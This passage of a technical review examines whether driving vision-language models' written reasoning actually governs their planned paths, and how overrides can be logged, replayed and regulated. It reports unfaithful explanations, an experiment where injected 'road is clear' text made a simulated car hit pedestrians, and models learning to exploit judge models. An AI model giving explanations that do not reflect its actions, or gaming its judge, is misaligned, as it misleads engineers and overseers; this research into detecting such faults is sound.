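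The main versions were based on a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and each had to plan the next three seconds. "Motion and route data" in the table means the car's speed, its positions over the past three seconds and the next point on its route, all given as text.

| Camera images | Written reasoning | Motion and route data | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
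| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.38 | 92.56 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.60 | 92.58 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.54 | 92.92 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79.19 | 54.56 |

Song and colleagues found that neither reasoning nor camera input improved the model's driving. Removing the motion and route data hurt performance far more than removing either. When they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17.

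They then falsified the motion data while keeping the images. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, the model still wrote correct reasoning, for example for a left turn, but its path went right. Every output they inspected had this contradiction. In another test, they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's real speed. The end of the path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car.

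Song and colleagues rewarded a version of the model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in each scene. It learned to mention most of them, but the false speed still moved its path by 5.77 metres.

These results are strong evidence that a model can write good reasoning without basing its driving on it, but weaker evidence that reasoning is useless for driving. A model without cameras scored 92.54, so the test hardly rewards seeing the road, let alone reasoning about it. In most of these scenes, a car can do well for three seconds by continuing its current motion, which would not work at the fallen tree.

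The study also can't show whether reasoning helps once the model can no longer use motion and route data as a shortcut. When Song and colleagues removed those data, they trained a model with reasoning but not a matching one without it.

### CausalDriveBench: contradictory reasons in one scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. It also measured how closely each model's path matched the human driver's. The two results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. The correlation is across models, so a single model's path could still depend on its text.

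A smaller experiment tested that directly. In one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light, Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with five contradictory versions: a pedestrian is approaching; the light has turned red, so brake hard; accelerate; turn left; and turn right. If the text controlled the path, each version should have produced a clearly different one.

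With camera images available, none of the four models tested responded noticeably to changes in their reasoning. OpenREAD began to respond when the researchers hid the images, and responded more when they also hid the car's recorded motion. Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond even then. When the researchers removed its reasoning altogether, its path also stayed almost the same as long as it had the images and the motion data.

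Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "ornamental". One scene is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and they judged the effects from plotted paths, without a numerical measure.

### Does Alpamayo 1.5 follow its own text?

All three studies found that the path depends much more on the images or the motion data than on the meaning of the text. DriveMind and the KAIST study also found cases where the text correctly followed the images but the path did not follow the text. The studies conflict over Alpamayo 1.5, whose path responded to changes in the text's meaning in the KAIST study but not in CausalDriveBench.

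Nguyen and colleagues' results support the KAIST study. On an empty street in CARLA, they inserted text about a pedestrian ahead, and Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel 0.35 metres less over two seconds. Text about a car had a similar effect, and text telling the model to accelerate increased the planned distance by 0.08 metres. The direction of each change matched the text's meaning. The effect built up in a closed-loop drive, and after 5.9 seconds of false warnings about a car, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it would have without them.

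The text could also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, so the text seems to have more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

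Alpamayo was trained on real images, so CARLA's graphics may weaken its visual evidence and exaggerate the effect of the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. The KAIST study still found an effect using real images in the format Alpamayo was built for, so unfamiliar graphics cannot be the whole explanation.

The single scene in CausalDriveBench is the weaker evidence. Oddly, the text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path there, even though the model had little other input left. The inserted reasoning may not have reached the path generator in its usual form. Alpamayo 1.5's text probably does influence its path, but too weakly and unevenly for a reader to infer the path from the text.

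### What this means for an override

Like the obstacle and pedestrian tests described earlier, these studies used complete driving models. Any conclusion about an override is therefore an inference, and it depends on what the slow model passes to the planner.

| Guidance | Can the written text affect the path? | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic instruction or a setting | The instruction does, by construction, unless a later component refuses it | Whether the stated reason produced the instruction |
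| A complete path | Only if the text shaped the model's path and the planner keeps it | Both of those links |
| Written text converted into features, as in HERMES | Yes | Whether the meaning matters or only the presence of text |
| Internal features, as in AsyncDriver | No, if the text is a separate output | Whether the text describes what the features did |

With a symbolic instruction, engineers can trace the last part of the chain, from the instruction to the planned path. In Agentic Fast-Slow Planning, the word "left" changes the costs in a search algorithm, so anyone can rerun the search with "keep" and compare the paths. The instruction's effect on the path is programmed rather than learned in training.

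The reason for the instruction is still uncertain. At the fallen tree, the model might write "the opposite lane is clear, so pass on the left" but output "left" whenever the car's lane is blocked, even if a van is coming. To test this, researchers could add an oncoming van to the scene and see whether the instruction changes. They could also edit the reasoning to mention a van and have the model generate the instruction again. Both tests are simpler than the KAIST study's because they only check whether a word changes, so researchers don't have to decide how many metres count as a response.

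If the model gives its decision first to save time, the reason it writes afterward cannot have produced that decision.

Foutter and colleagues' results suggest where such a chain is likely to break. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a decision from a fixed list, and then outputs a path. On about 20,000 scenes, Gemini judged whether each step was consistent with another. Before any reinforcement learning, the results were as follows:

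| Link | Consistent |
|---|---|
| Description fits the images | 48.0% |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5% |
| Decision fits the justification | 95.1% |
| Path fits the decision | 60.1% |

A symbolic override replaces the last link with software designed to follow the decision. It doesn't improve the first link, so the car could reliably carry out an instruction based on a false description. Consistency between decisions and justifications is necessary, but it doesn't show that the justifications led to the decisions. Decisions can fit their justifications 95.1% of the time even if the model settled on each decision first and then produced a justification to suit it.

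A model's description of the scene can also have no effect on its decision. Senna often mentioned a stopped vehicle, but it was no more likely to recommend slowing down when it did.

Internal features are harder to explain. AsyncDriver's language model passes the planner a vector and writes no text. A designer could have the model write an explanation as well, but the planner would never receive it, so editing "slowing for the tree" to "speeding up on a clear road" could not change the planned path. The explanation might still be accurate, since it would come from the same model as the vector, but the design would not ensure that.

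ORION is the closest tested case, because its language model passes information to the path generator through a vector. The model wrote its text before computing the vector, yet the meaning of the text hardly affected the path. A sentence written separately from the vector would have even less connection to the path.

One advantage of an override over a complete driving model is that researchers can run the same scene with and without the guidance. The stated reason must explain the difference between the two paths. If the planner would have gone round the tree anyway, "I steered left to avoid the tree" is a poor explanation of what the language model contributed.

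### Can reasoning help without being faithful?

A supporter of these models could reply that faithfulness doesn't matter if the car drives better. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, and reasoning can be either one without the other. For example, training a model to write about hazards might improve the internal features that the path generator uses, even if the path generator doesn't use the finished text.

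There is some evidence that training on text can improve a model's driving even if the text doesn't explain what the car does. In GraphPilot, a driving model trained with written scene graphs drove better even when it no longer received them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that a faster model may likewise keep the gains from training on reasoning, while its reasoning no longer faithfully explains its driving.

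Foutter and colleagues also compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often became more accurate even where a human annotator judged the reasoning unchanged or worse. Driving can therefore improve without better explanations. The comparison can't show that the reasoning contributed to the improvement, since the extra training could have improved the path generator directly.

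DriveMind is evidence against the reply, because models trained with and without reasoning scored the same. However, its test was too easy for models that simply extrapolate the car's motion, so the result is stronger evidence against a benefit from reasoning in ordinary driving than in long-tail cases.

In the KAIST study, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, while a wrong decision in the text moved it by 0.64 metres more. A likely explanation is that correct text mostly repeats what the model has already taken from the images, so losing it has little effect, whereas false text changes the path. In such a model, generating the reasoning while driving would add delay and a new source of error for little benefit. The study cannot confirm this, because it measured only how far the paths moved, not whether they became better or worse.

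Faithful reasoning might still help most in rare cases, where the car's recent motion is a poor guide to what it should do next. Foutter and colleagues tested this by training one planner only for accurate paths and another with an added reward from Pinocchio, a model that scores how consistent the reasoning is. The added reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43.4% to 61.4%, but also raised the average path error from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. On the scenes with inserted hazards, the path responded properly in 21 scenes (31.8%) with the added reward and 16 (24.2%) without it, a difference too small to be reliable.

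The reply is therefore reasonable as a claim about driving, though there is little evidence for it. It does not support the claim that the text makes the car transparent. If a language model is used only to improve the path, closed-loop tests can show whether it does, and its explanations can be ignored. But if engineers use the explanations to find faults, unfaithful text can lead them to fix the wrong component. If a safety check accepts guidance because the stated reason sounds right, unfaithful text can lead it to approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

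Nguyen and colleagues point out that tying the path more closely to the text makes Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning more faithful but also lets a false statement affect the steering and brakes, as it did when the car hit the pedestrian. A symbolic override can limit this danger because a controller can still reject the instruction.

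## How can an override be checked after the event?

A language model's written reason may have had little effect on the car's path, so an engineer or crash investigator needs other evidence to explain an override. They have four questions to answer, partly from a log and partly from a replay, in which engineers run the software again on the recorded drive with something changed.

| Question | What a log can show | What needs a replay |
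|---|---|---|
| Why did the gate call the model? | The gate's inputs, score and threshold | Which input made the difference, if the gate is learned |
| What did the model see? | The images and text it received, and how old they were | Whether the hazard in them affected the answer |
| What did it tell the planner? | The guidance, and whether a later component refused it | What the guidance did to the path, if it was a feature vector |
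| What would have happened without it? | The planner's own path at that moment, if the car stored it | Everything after that moment |

### Why a learned gate is hard to explain

If a gate calls the model every five seconds, each call is easy to trace because a timer triggers it. Engineers can also easily trace a call in *LLM-Assist* by rerunning the gate's short simulation to see whether a predicted collision or slow progress pushed the best score below the threshold.

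A log can record that ASSCG's learned gate queried the language model at frame 22, along with the gate's numerical inputs and outputs. But the decision depends on thousands of learned weights, a scene summary that people cannot read, and the network's memory of earlier frames, so no line of code identifies the van as the reason for the query.

Engineers can test the gate that decides when to call the language model by changing its recorded input and running it again. Suppose the gate calls the model when its score exceeds 0.70, and the score was 0.81. If erasing a parked van from the input lowers the score to 0.40, the van mattered to that call. This explains only that call, not the gate's general behaviour. The test can also miss a cause. If a van and a cyclist would each have triggered the call alone, the gate will still call the model when only one of them is erased.

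A replay like this works only if the gate starts with the same memory it had originally, so the log must store that memory or all the frames that produced it. The log should also include the gate's score when the gate does not call the model, because engineers cannot investigate missed calls without it.

### The log of a braking override

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the fallen tree is 40 metres ahead but missing from the planner's object list. A learned gate that uses camera images calls a vision-language model, which returns an instruction to stop. A useful log might contain the following:

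| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Car's state | 10 m/s, centre of lane |
| 0.0 s | Planner's object list | No object in the lane |
| 0.0 s | Gate | Score 0.81, threshold 0.70, call; memory stored |
| 0.0 s | Model's input | Camera image and full prompt |
| 1.0 s | Model's output | "Tree across lane. Stop." |
| 1.0 s | Age of image | 1.0 s, during which the car moved 10 m |
| 1.0 s | Planner's path without guidance | Continue at 10 m/s |
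| 1.0 s | Controller's check | Accepted, braking limited to 2 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | Planner's path with guidance | Stop in 25 m |
| 6.0 s | Outcome | Stopped 5 m before the tree |

The log must also record the version of every component and any randomness settings. If the model runs remotely, its provider may later change or withdraw it, and engineers could no longer test how it would have responded to a different image. They could still replay the planner, because the log contains the model's original answer.

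The log entries show what the model received and what instruction it gave. They also show that the instruction changed the path, because they include the planner's path with and without it. The car can run the planner twice at that step to record both paths, or engineers can compute the missing one later from the stored inputs.

A replay without guidance is harder to define when the language model passes internal features to the planner. ASSCG's vector of zeros removes the guidance, but a planner trained with a language model may still drive differently from one trained without it. An investigator should state which planner the replay used.

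### Replaying the drive without the override

The log shows only that the planner would have continued at that moment. To find out whether the car would have hit the tree, engineers remove the instruction at 1.0 seconds and let the planner keep driving in a simulator. At a steady 10 metres per second, the car reaches the tree at 4.0 seconds.

But the planner might have detected the tree later. If it had detected the tree at 15 metres and braked at once at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 8.3 metres. In that case, the car would have avoided the tree without the override, which only made the stop gentler. If the planner had detected the tree only at 8 metres, the car would have hit it at about 7 km/h.

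The recorded images alone are not enough to settle this, because at 3.0 seconds the real car was 14 metres from the tree, while the replayed car is 10 metres away and moving faster. The simulator has to generate what the cameras would have captured from the replayed car's position. NVIDIA's AlpaSim can do this because it lets a model drive through scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. The result depends on whether the planner's perception responds to a reconstructed tree as it would to a real one. A useful first check is to replay the drive with the override left in. If the simulated car doesn't stop roughly where the real one did, the replay without the override isn't reliable either.

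If the planner involves randomness, one replay without the override is not enough. The override probably prevented a crash if 70 of 100 such replays end in one, but probably did not if only 5 do.

### Road users who would have reacted

A replay is much less reliable when other people reacted to what the car did. Suppose the override slows the car, and a cyclist waiting to cross sees this and sets off. If engineers replay the event without the override, the recorded cyclist still sets off, but now in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The replay shows a collision, although a real cyclist would probably have waited, so engineers would wrongly credit the override with preventing a crash.

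Simulated road users who react can cause the opposite error. If the cyclist always gives way instantly, the replay may miss a crash that a distracted cyclist would have had. Investigators can run the replay under several assumptions, such as reaction times from half a second to two seconds. If the car hits the tree in every run, the cyclist's behaviour doesn't affect that finding. If the result changes with the reaction time, the replay is inconclusive.

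The problem grows as the simulated car moves away from its recorded path. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim on 888 reconstructed clips. In 300 of them, the simulated car was at some point more than 30 metres from where the recorded car had been. At that distance, the recorded movements of other road users are a poor guide to what they would have done. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to find ASSCG's failure intervals in real drives.

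### Scoring the reasoning automatically

A fleet of cars can produce far more reasoning traces than people can read, so researchers use software to pick out the suspicious ones. *When Reasoning Helps Action* uses a simple word search to find traces with phrases such as "slow down" or "yield", then checks whether the car decelerates. This catches a car that speeds up after its model has written "stop", but it also passes a car that was already slowing for another reason.

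Most other methods use a language model as a judge. The score may reflect the quirks of a particular judge, so *When Reasoning Helps Action* rechecked 100 scenes with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chembu and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, whose overall scores had a correlation of 0.97. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, but both judges might overrate the same kind of fluent but unfaithful explanation.

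A judge should also see only the evidence that was available when the car acted. Someone who knows that the car later hit a tree may give a vague warning about "an obstruction" too much credit. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors that compare a model's reasoning with its path, two of the researchers labelled examples using video that stopped at the moment of planning.

### Pinocchio: five checks multiplied together

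Pinocchio, from Foutter and colleagues, judges whether their planner's scene description, justification, decision and path are consistent. It makes five comparisons, each with a result R of 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent:

- Does the description fit the camera image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
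- Does the path also fit the justification?

The last comparison is needed because a label can lose information. "Speed adaptation" is on the planner's fixed list of decisions and covers any change of speed for a feature such as a bend. A path that speeds up for the bend could therefore match the label even if the justification was to slow down.

The score for the whole trace is the product:

F = R(image, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, decision) × R(decision, path) × R(justification, path)

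A single inconsistency therefore makes F zero. For example, a trace that correctly describes the fallen tree, justifies stopping and outputs "stop" still fails if the path continues at 10 metres per second.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a planner must pass the check to be faithful in a strict sense, where each step depends only on the step before it. A planner that is faithful in this sense would always score 1 with a perfect judge. The proof assumes that a step which depends on the previous one also makes sense in light of it. A model that reliably sped up whenever it wrote "slow down" would break this assumption, because its actions would depend on its text but it would still fail the check.

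Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check is not sufficient. A planner that is only continuing an earlier slowdown can still produce a consistent explanation about the tree and score 1. Detecting this would require editing the text or the scene.

### How Pinocchio was trained and tested

The idea came partly from the comparison, described earlier, of 200 Alpamayo outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new reasoning. When the old and new reasoning were similar in quality, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

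To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 traces, some with deliberate errors, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each comparison. Four people separately labelled 100 traces. Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the comparison. Pinocchio then learned to reproduce Gemini's labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent examples, was 87% overall. It was lowest, at 78%, for the comparison between description and justification.

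Pinocchio's accuracy is good enough for a training signal but less adequate for an audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces are inconsistent, and Pinocchio is right 87% of the time on consistent and inconsistent traces alike. It would flag about 44 of the inconsistent traces and 124 of the consistent ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of traces from the planner trained with Pinocchio's reward passed all five checks. The rate was 57.5% for a planner rewarded for matching expert reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. These gains, reported as "4%" and "18%" in the paper's abstract, are in percentage points. On about 15,000 American scenes, the gains were slightly smaller, at 2.4 and 17.4 points.

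Descriptions from the planner trained with Pinocchio fitted the images in 69.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the planner rewarded for matching expert reasoning. The Pinocchio planner's advantage came from paths that fitted the text. An override could therefore score well overall and still recognise hazards poorly.

Foutter and colleagues report that their planner was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5 on the 66 scenes with inserted hazards. Its text and path were both proper responses, with the hazard stated as the reason, in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three for Alpamayo. A difference of two scenes is far too small to establish that training for consistency helps in rare cases.

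In this study, Gemini also wrote the reasoning used to train the planner, labelled Pinocchio's training data, inserted the hazards and judged the results. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the planner learning to produce output that Gemini accepts. New human judgements of the final planners would test this more directly than the 100 traces labelled before training.

The five checks would need one change to work on a symbolic override. The judge would also need the controller's log entry, to tell a rejected instruction from a fault. If the model's instruction is "left" and the controller rejects it because a van is coming, the path contradicts the decision even though the system worked as intended.

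### AlpaJudge: one score for training and assessment

NVIDIA used a similar judge, AlpaJudge, to develop Alpamayo 2 Edge. AlpaJudge evaluates reasoning traces, selects training examples and supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese news article on the release, describes two versions, one of which compares the model's explanation with a reference explanation without using images. That version therefore cannot check whether either explanation fits the scene.

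The other version needs no reference. It receives images from two front cameras, the explanation, and a summary of the car's manoeuvres before and after the decision. Two criteria, whether the explanation matches the action and whether the action is safe, make up 60% of its score. The remaining 40% covers evidence in the scene, completeness and causal consistency. Because it uses the car's later manoeuvres, it cannot run while the car is driving, but it could score a log afterwards.

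A weighted average penalizes a low score on one part less than Pinocchio's product does. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a trace with a perfect action score and 0.25 for its reasoning still gets 0.7. An investigator looking for unsupported reasons would therefore need the separate scores.

NVIDIA calls AlpaJudge "human-calibrated", and an experiment with the larger Alpamayo 2 Super shows why this matters. The researchers trained the model with two different rewards and measured the improvement with both an automated score and human ratings:

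| Reward used in training | Gain in automated score | Gain in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaJudge | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Baseline reward | 13.4% | 1.8% |

Anyone who looked only at the automated score would have chosen the baseline reward, but people thought it barely improved the explanations. With AlpaJudge, the automated score and human judgements rose together, which is good evidence that its score tracked human opinion in this experiment.

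The judge's agreement with human ratings may not last. A model trained to raise a score can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, for example by mentioning every visible vehicle because the judge rewards completeness. If developers then use the same judge to assess the model, this will look like an improvement. It is safer to use a different judge for assessment and to collect new human ratings after each round of training. Even then, the ratings measure whether an explanation seems right, and a convincing explanation can be unfaithful.

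### Do explanations help people predict the car?

An explanation is useful to a passenger or safety driver if it helps them predict what the car will do. If it only increases their trust, it may be dangerous, because they may stop watching a car that is about to fail.

People's preferences are weak evidence on this question. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), two annotators compared pairs of explanations for 100 scenes. A model wrote one explanation in each pair with access to the path the car later took and the other without it. The annotators preferred the explanation written without the path in 60.5% of their judgements and the one written with it in 24.0%, and the rest were ties. This is a reason not to ask a model to explain a crash once it knows the outcome. But the annotators rated the quality of the text and did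 not have to predict anything.

A direct test would show people several of the car's interventions and explain them to only half of the participants. Everyone would then watch new scenes that stop just before the car acts, predict whether it will brake, and say how much they trust it. If the explanations raise trust but not the number of correct predictions, they do harm. The test should include scenes in which the car fails, because a participant who always expects sensible driving could otherwise do well without understanding the car.

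Alpamayo 1.5 would be a good candidate, since its stated direction predicted its path no better than a coin flip in the KAIST study.

### What the rules require a car to record

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, explains in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) that the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on pass/fail tests.

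The rules include a recorder called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, it must log the time of events such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and fallback responses. In a triggering event such as a collision, it must also record a continuous series of data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from a British transport research organisation, explains that this data helps to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" (ADS means automated driving system.)

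Neither question covers why the system responded as it did. A language model can change the planner's path while the automated system stays on, within its design conditions and without a fallback, so the override may leave no entry in the event log. If the override prevents a crash, there may be no continuous recording either. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the working group on recorders was still clarifying what a near miss is in March 2026. Hard braking is not an easy substitute as a recording trigger. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses.

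Recorded camera images would help show what input the model had. The working group agreed to require them from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the draft of No. 185. But a slow model may have used an older image. If the car calls a model every 5 seconds and each answer takes 4.4 seconds, the guidance in use at the moment of a crash can be based on an image 9.4 seconds old, which the required recording would miss.

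None of these provisions requires a car to store a gate's score, the guidance or a reasoning trace. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global technical regulation does not mandate any particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore comply without a language model, or with one whose outputs it never saves.

EU and US rules do not fill the gap. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires event data recorders in automated vehicles, but conventional recorders respond to physical events. The recorder rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, define these as a crash, another occurrence that reaches a trigger threshold, or the firing of a restraint such as an airbag. In the US, the global technical regulation has no force until regulators write its provisions into national rules. The existing federal rule specifies what crash data an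 event data recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, but it does not cover a model's reasons.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed exploring explainability as a way to find the root causes of failures and correct them, possibly by amending No. 185 or its guidance. For an override, the fields in the braking log would be more useful for this purpose than a requirement to store an explanation, because engineers can replay them and test whether the explanation is true.

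## Would one reasoning model, or a planner without language, do better?

Many of an override's problems come from the connection between the language model and the planner. The model's guidance can be out of date, the planner's own output can outweigh it, and the gate can call the model at the wrong moment. Three rival designs avoid this connection: a single network that both reasons and drives, a planner trained with help from a language model that is not used in the car, and a planner improved without language.

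### AutoVLA: one model with two modes

The best argument for a single model is that training it to produce better paths also changes its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Suppose instead that an override's language model outputs "left" at the fallen tree, and the planner turns this into a path that clips the trunk. Training can correct the planner, but the correction does not easily reach the language model, because the two exchange only a word from a fixed list. In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that DriveVLM's separate modules complicate the design and make training more demanding.

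AutoVLA is based on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues added 2,048 tokens to its vocabulary, each representing half a second of vehicle movement, so the model writes a five-second path as ten tokens. When it wrote coordinates as ordinary text instead, its NAVSIM score fell from 80.54 to 71.31. The text format may therefore explain some of GPT-3's trouble writing paths in *LLM-Assist*.

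Before the path, AutoVLA writes either a short fixed phrase (fast mode) or an analysis of the scene, the important objects, their likely intentions and the right decision (slow mode). It learns when to use each mode by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = driving score − λ × penalty for long reasoning,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For each scene, the model generates a group of answers, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Suppose a short answer and a long one both achieve a driving score of 0.9, and the long one loses 0.1 for its length. Training then favours the short answer. If the long answer scores 0.9 and the short one only 0.6, training favours the long answer despite the penalty.

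This stage raised the NAVSIM score from 80.54 to 89.11 and cut the average computing time over 500 scenes by 66.8%. The reward used the NAVSIM score, so some of the gain may be specific to that measure. Two planners without a language model, Hydra-MDP and Centaur, scored higher in the same comparison, at 91.26 and 92.10.

AutoVLA also provides some evidence that learning to reason helps. On nuPlan data, a version trained with reasoning did no better than one trained only on paths when there were fewer than 50,000 training samples, but it did better with more. DriveMind found no benefit from reasoning, but its roughly 50,000 scenes may have been too few to show one.

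### What the car loses without a separate planner

In AutoVLA's timing test, the fast mode took 1.07 seconds on average. The slow mode averaged 10.5 seconds and ranged from 7.6 to 13.7. A car at 50 km/h travels 146 metres in 10.5 seconds. With an override, the fast planner would keep producing new paths during that time. AutoVLA has no second planner, and its last path covers only five seconds, so the car would reach the end of that path before the slow mode finished, even in its fastest run.

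AutoVLA's closed-loop results on Bench2Drive do not reflect its planning delay. It planned twice per simulated second, although even its fast mode takes about a second, so the simulator must have waited for it. A version without the reinforcement learning achieved a driving score of 78.84 and a success rate of 57.73%, slightly better than ORION's 77.74 and 54.62%.

A single model can be much faster than this, as Alpamayo 2 Edge's reported delay of under 0.2 seconds shows. However, no separate model checks its decisions. If its visual features don't capture the fallen tree, its reasoning and its path will probably both fail to account for it. A verified safety layer could still supervise the model, but it would catch only the kinds of hazard its designers had planned for.

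Engineers can also no longer compare the planner's path with and without the guidance. AutoVLA's text is a poor substitute for that comparison, since changing the text's meaning barely changed the path in the KAIST study.

### Counterfactual VLA: a model that checks its own plan

A single model can partly make up for the missing second opinion by criticising its own plan. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, built such a model at NVIDIA:

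1. The model writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds in words, such as "keep speed" or "left lane change", with a time span for each.
2. It then writes either "Action:" or "Thinking:". After "Action:", it goes straight to the path.
3. After "Thinking:", it describes what would happen if it followed the plan and writes a corrected one.
4. It generates a path from the final plan.

The model learned from its own mistakes when to reason. Peng and colleagues looked for training scenes where its path was more than 0.5 metres from the human's and where supplying the correct plan in words would have reduced the error. They then used a larger model to explain what was wrong with the original plan. Training a gate on the model's errors is more direct than grading how busy a scene looks. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) describes another model with fast and slow modes, AdaThinkDrive, which starts from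 hand-written rules that sort scenes into simple and challenging.

Counterfactual VLA used reasoning in 8% to 22% of cases, depending on the version, most often in lane changes, turns and scenes with pedestrians or cyclists. In one example, its first plan was to drive on, but after generating text about a pedestrian crossing ahead, it changed the plan to slowing down and waiting. This kind of correction could help with the failure that Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5, where the model's features encoded an obstacle but its planned path did not account for it.

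For each scene, the model generates six paths. The table shows the displacement error of the best path and the average error over all six, for versions of the model without route information.

| Version | How often it reasons | Best path (m) | Average path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in words, no self-checking | Never | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with extra training on the difficult scenes | Never | 0.791 | 1.504 |
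| Counterfactual VLA, free to choose | 14.8% | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning blocked | Never | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning forced | Always | 0.932 | 2.114 |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the best of the model's six paths, where error is lowest when the model can choose whether to reason. But a car drives only one path, and there is no way to know in advance which of the six is closest to what a human would do. On the average path, the model did better when it never reasoned. Extra training on difficult scenes, without any reasoning text, accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in the best path.

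Forcing the model to reason made its paths much worse, probably because it had learned to criticise only bad plans and so made needless corrections to good ones. A single model can therefore also have failure intervals, and it still needs a good gate, though one inside the network.

Collision rates give some support to self-checking, falling from 2.24% for the first version in the table to 1.91% for Counterfactual VLA. There is no collision rate for the version with reasoning blocked, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the extra training. All the tests were open-loop, and other groups cannot repeat them because the data is private to NVIDIA.

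Self-checking also takes time. The model wrote 257 tokens on average when forced to reason and 87 when reasoning was blocked. At 56 tokens per second, the speed of the model that *FlashDrive* profiled, writing the output would take 4.6 seconds with reasoning and 1.6 seconds with only the plan in words.

### DiMA: a language model that stays out of the car

If much of the benefit comes from training, the language model may not need to run in the car. Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues (2025) designed DiMA around this idea in *Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*.

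During training, a planner such as VAD and a language model share one scene encoder. The encoder turns camera images into separate sets of features for the car, other road users, the map and the scene viewed from above. Both models learn to plan a path from these features. The language model also answers questions about the scene, fills in hidden features, predicts future ones and learns from edited scenes. Training on these tasks also adjusts the shared encoder, which gives the planner better features. The planner is also trained to make its internal features resemble the language model's, a technique called distillation. Only the encoder and planner have to run in the car, so the language model adds no delay.

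Hegde and colleagues report that DiMA reduces the planner's path error by 37%, its collision rate by 80% and its error in long-tail scenes by 44%. They also added the parts one at a time to a small version of VAD:

| Training | Path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD alone | 0.60 | 0.29% |
| With a language model that receives only the view from above | 0.62 | 0.26% |
| With a language model that receives all the features | 0.52 | 0.21% |
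| Plus distillation | 0.48 | 0.19% |
| Plus hidden features, prediction and edited scenes | 0.38 | 0.15% |

The collision rate fell by about half here, so the 80% reduction does not apply to every version. The last row accounts for almost half of the improvement in path error. A network without language could also learn to fill in hidden features or predict future ones, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would gain as much. So the table is good evidence that richer training helps, but weaker evidence that the planner acquired a language model's general knowledge.

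The most direct test of whether the knowledge carries over is a three-point turn, which appears in the validation data but not the training data. DiMA's error was 1.06 metres, compared with 1.57 for VAD and 1.18 for TOKEN, a planner that uses a language model while driving. The result is encouraging, but the test measured open-loop displacement error and covered an unfamiliar manoeuvre, not an unfamiliar hazard such as a burning vehicle.

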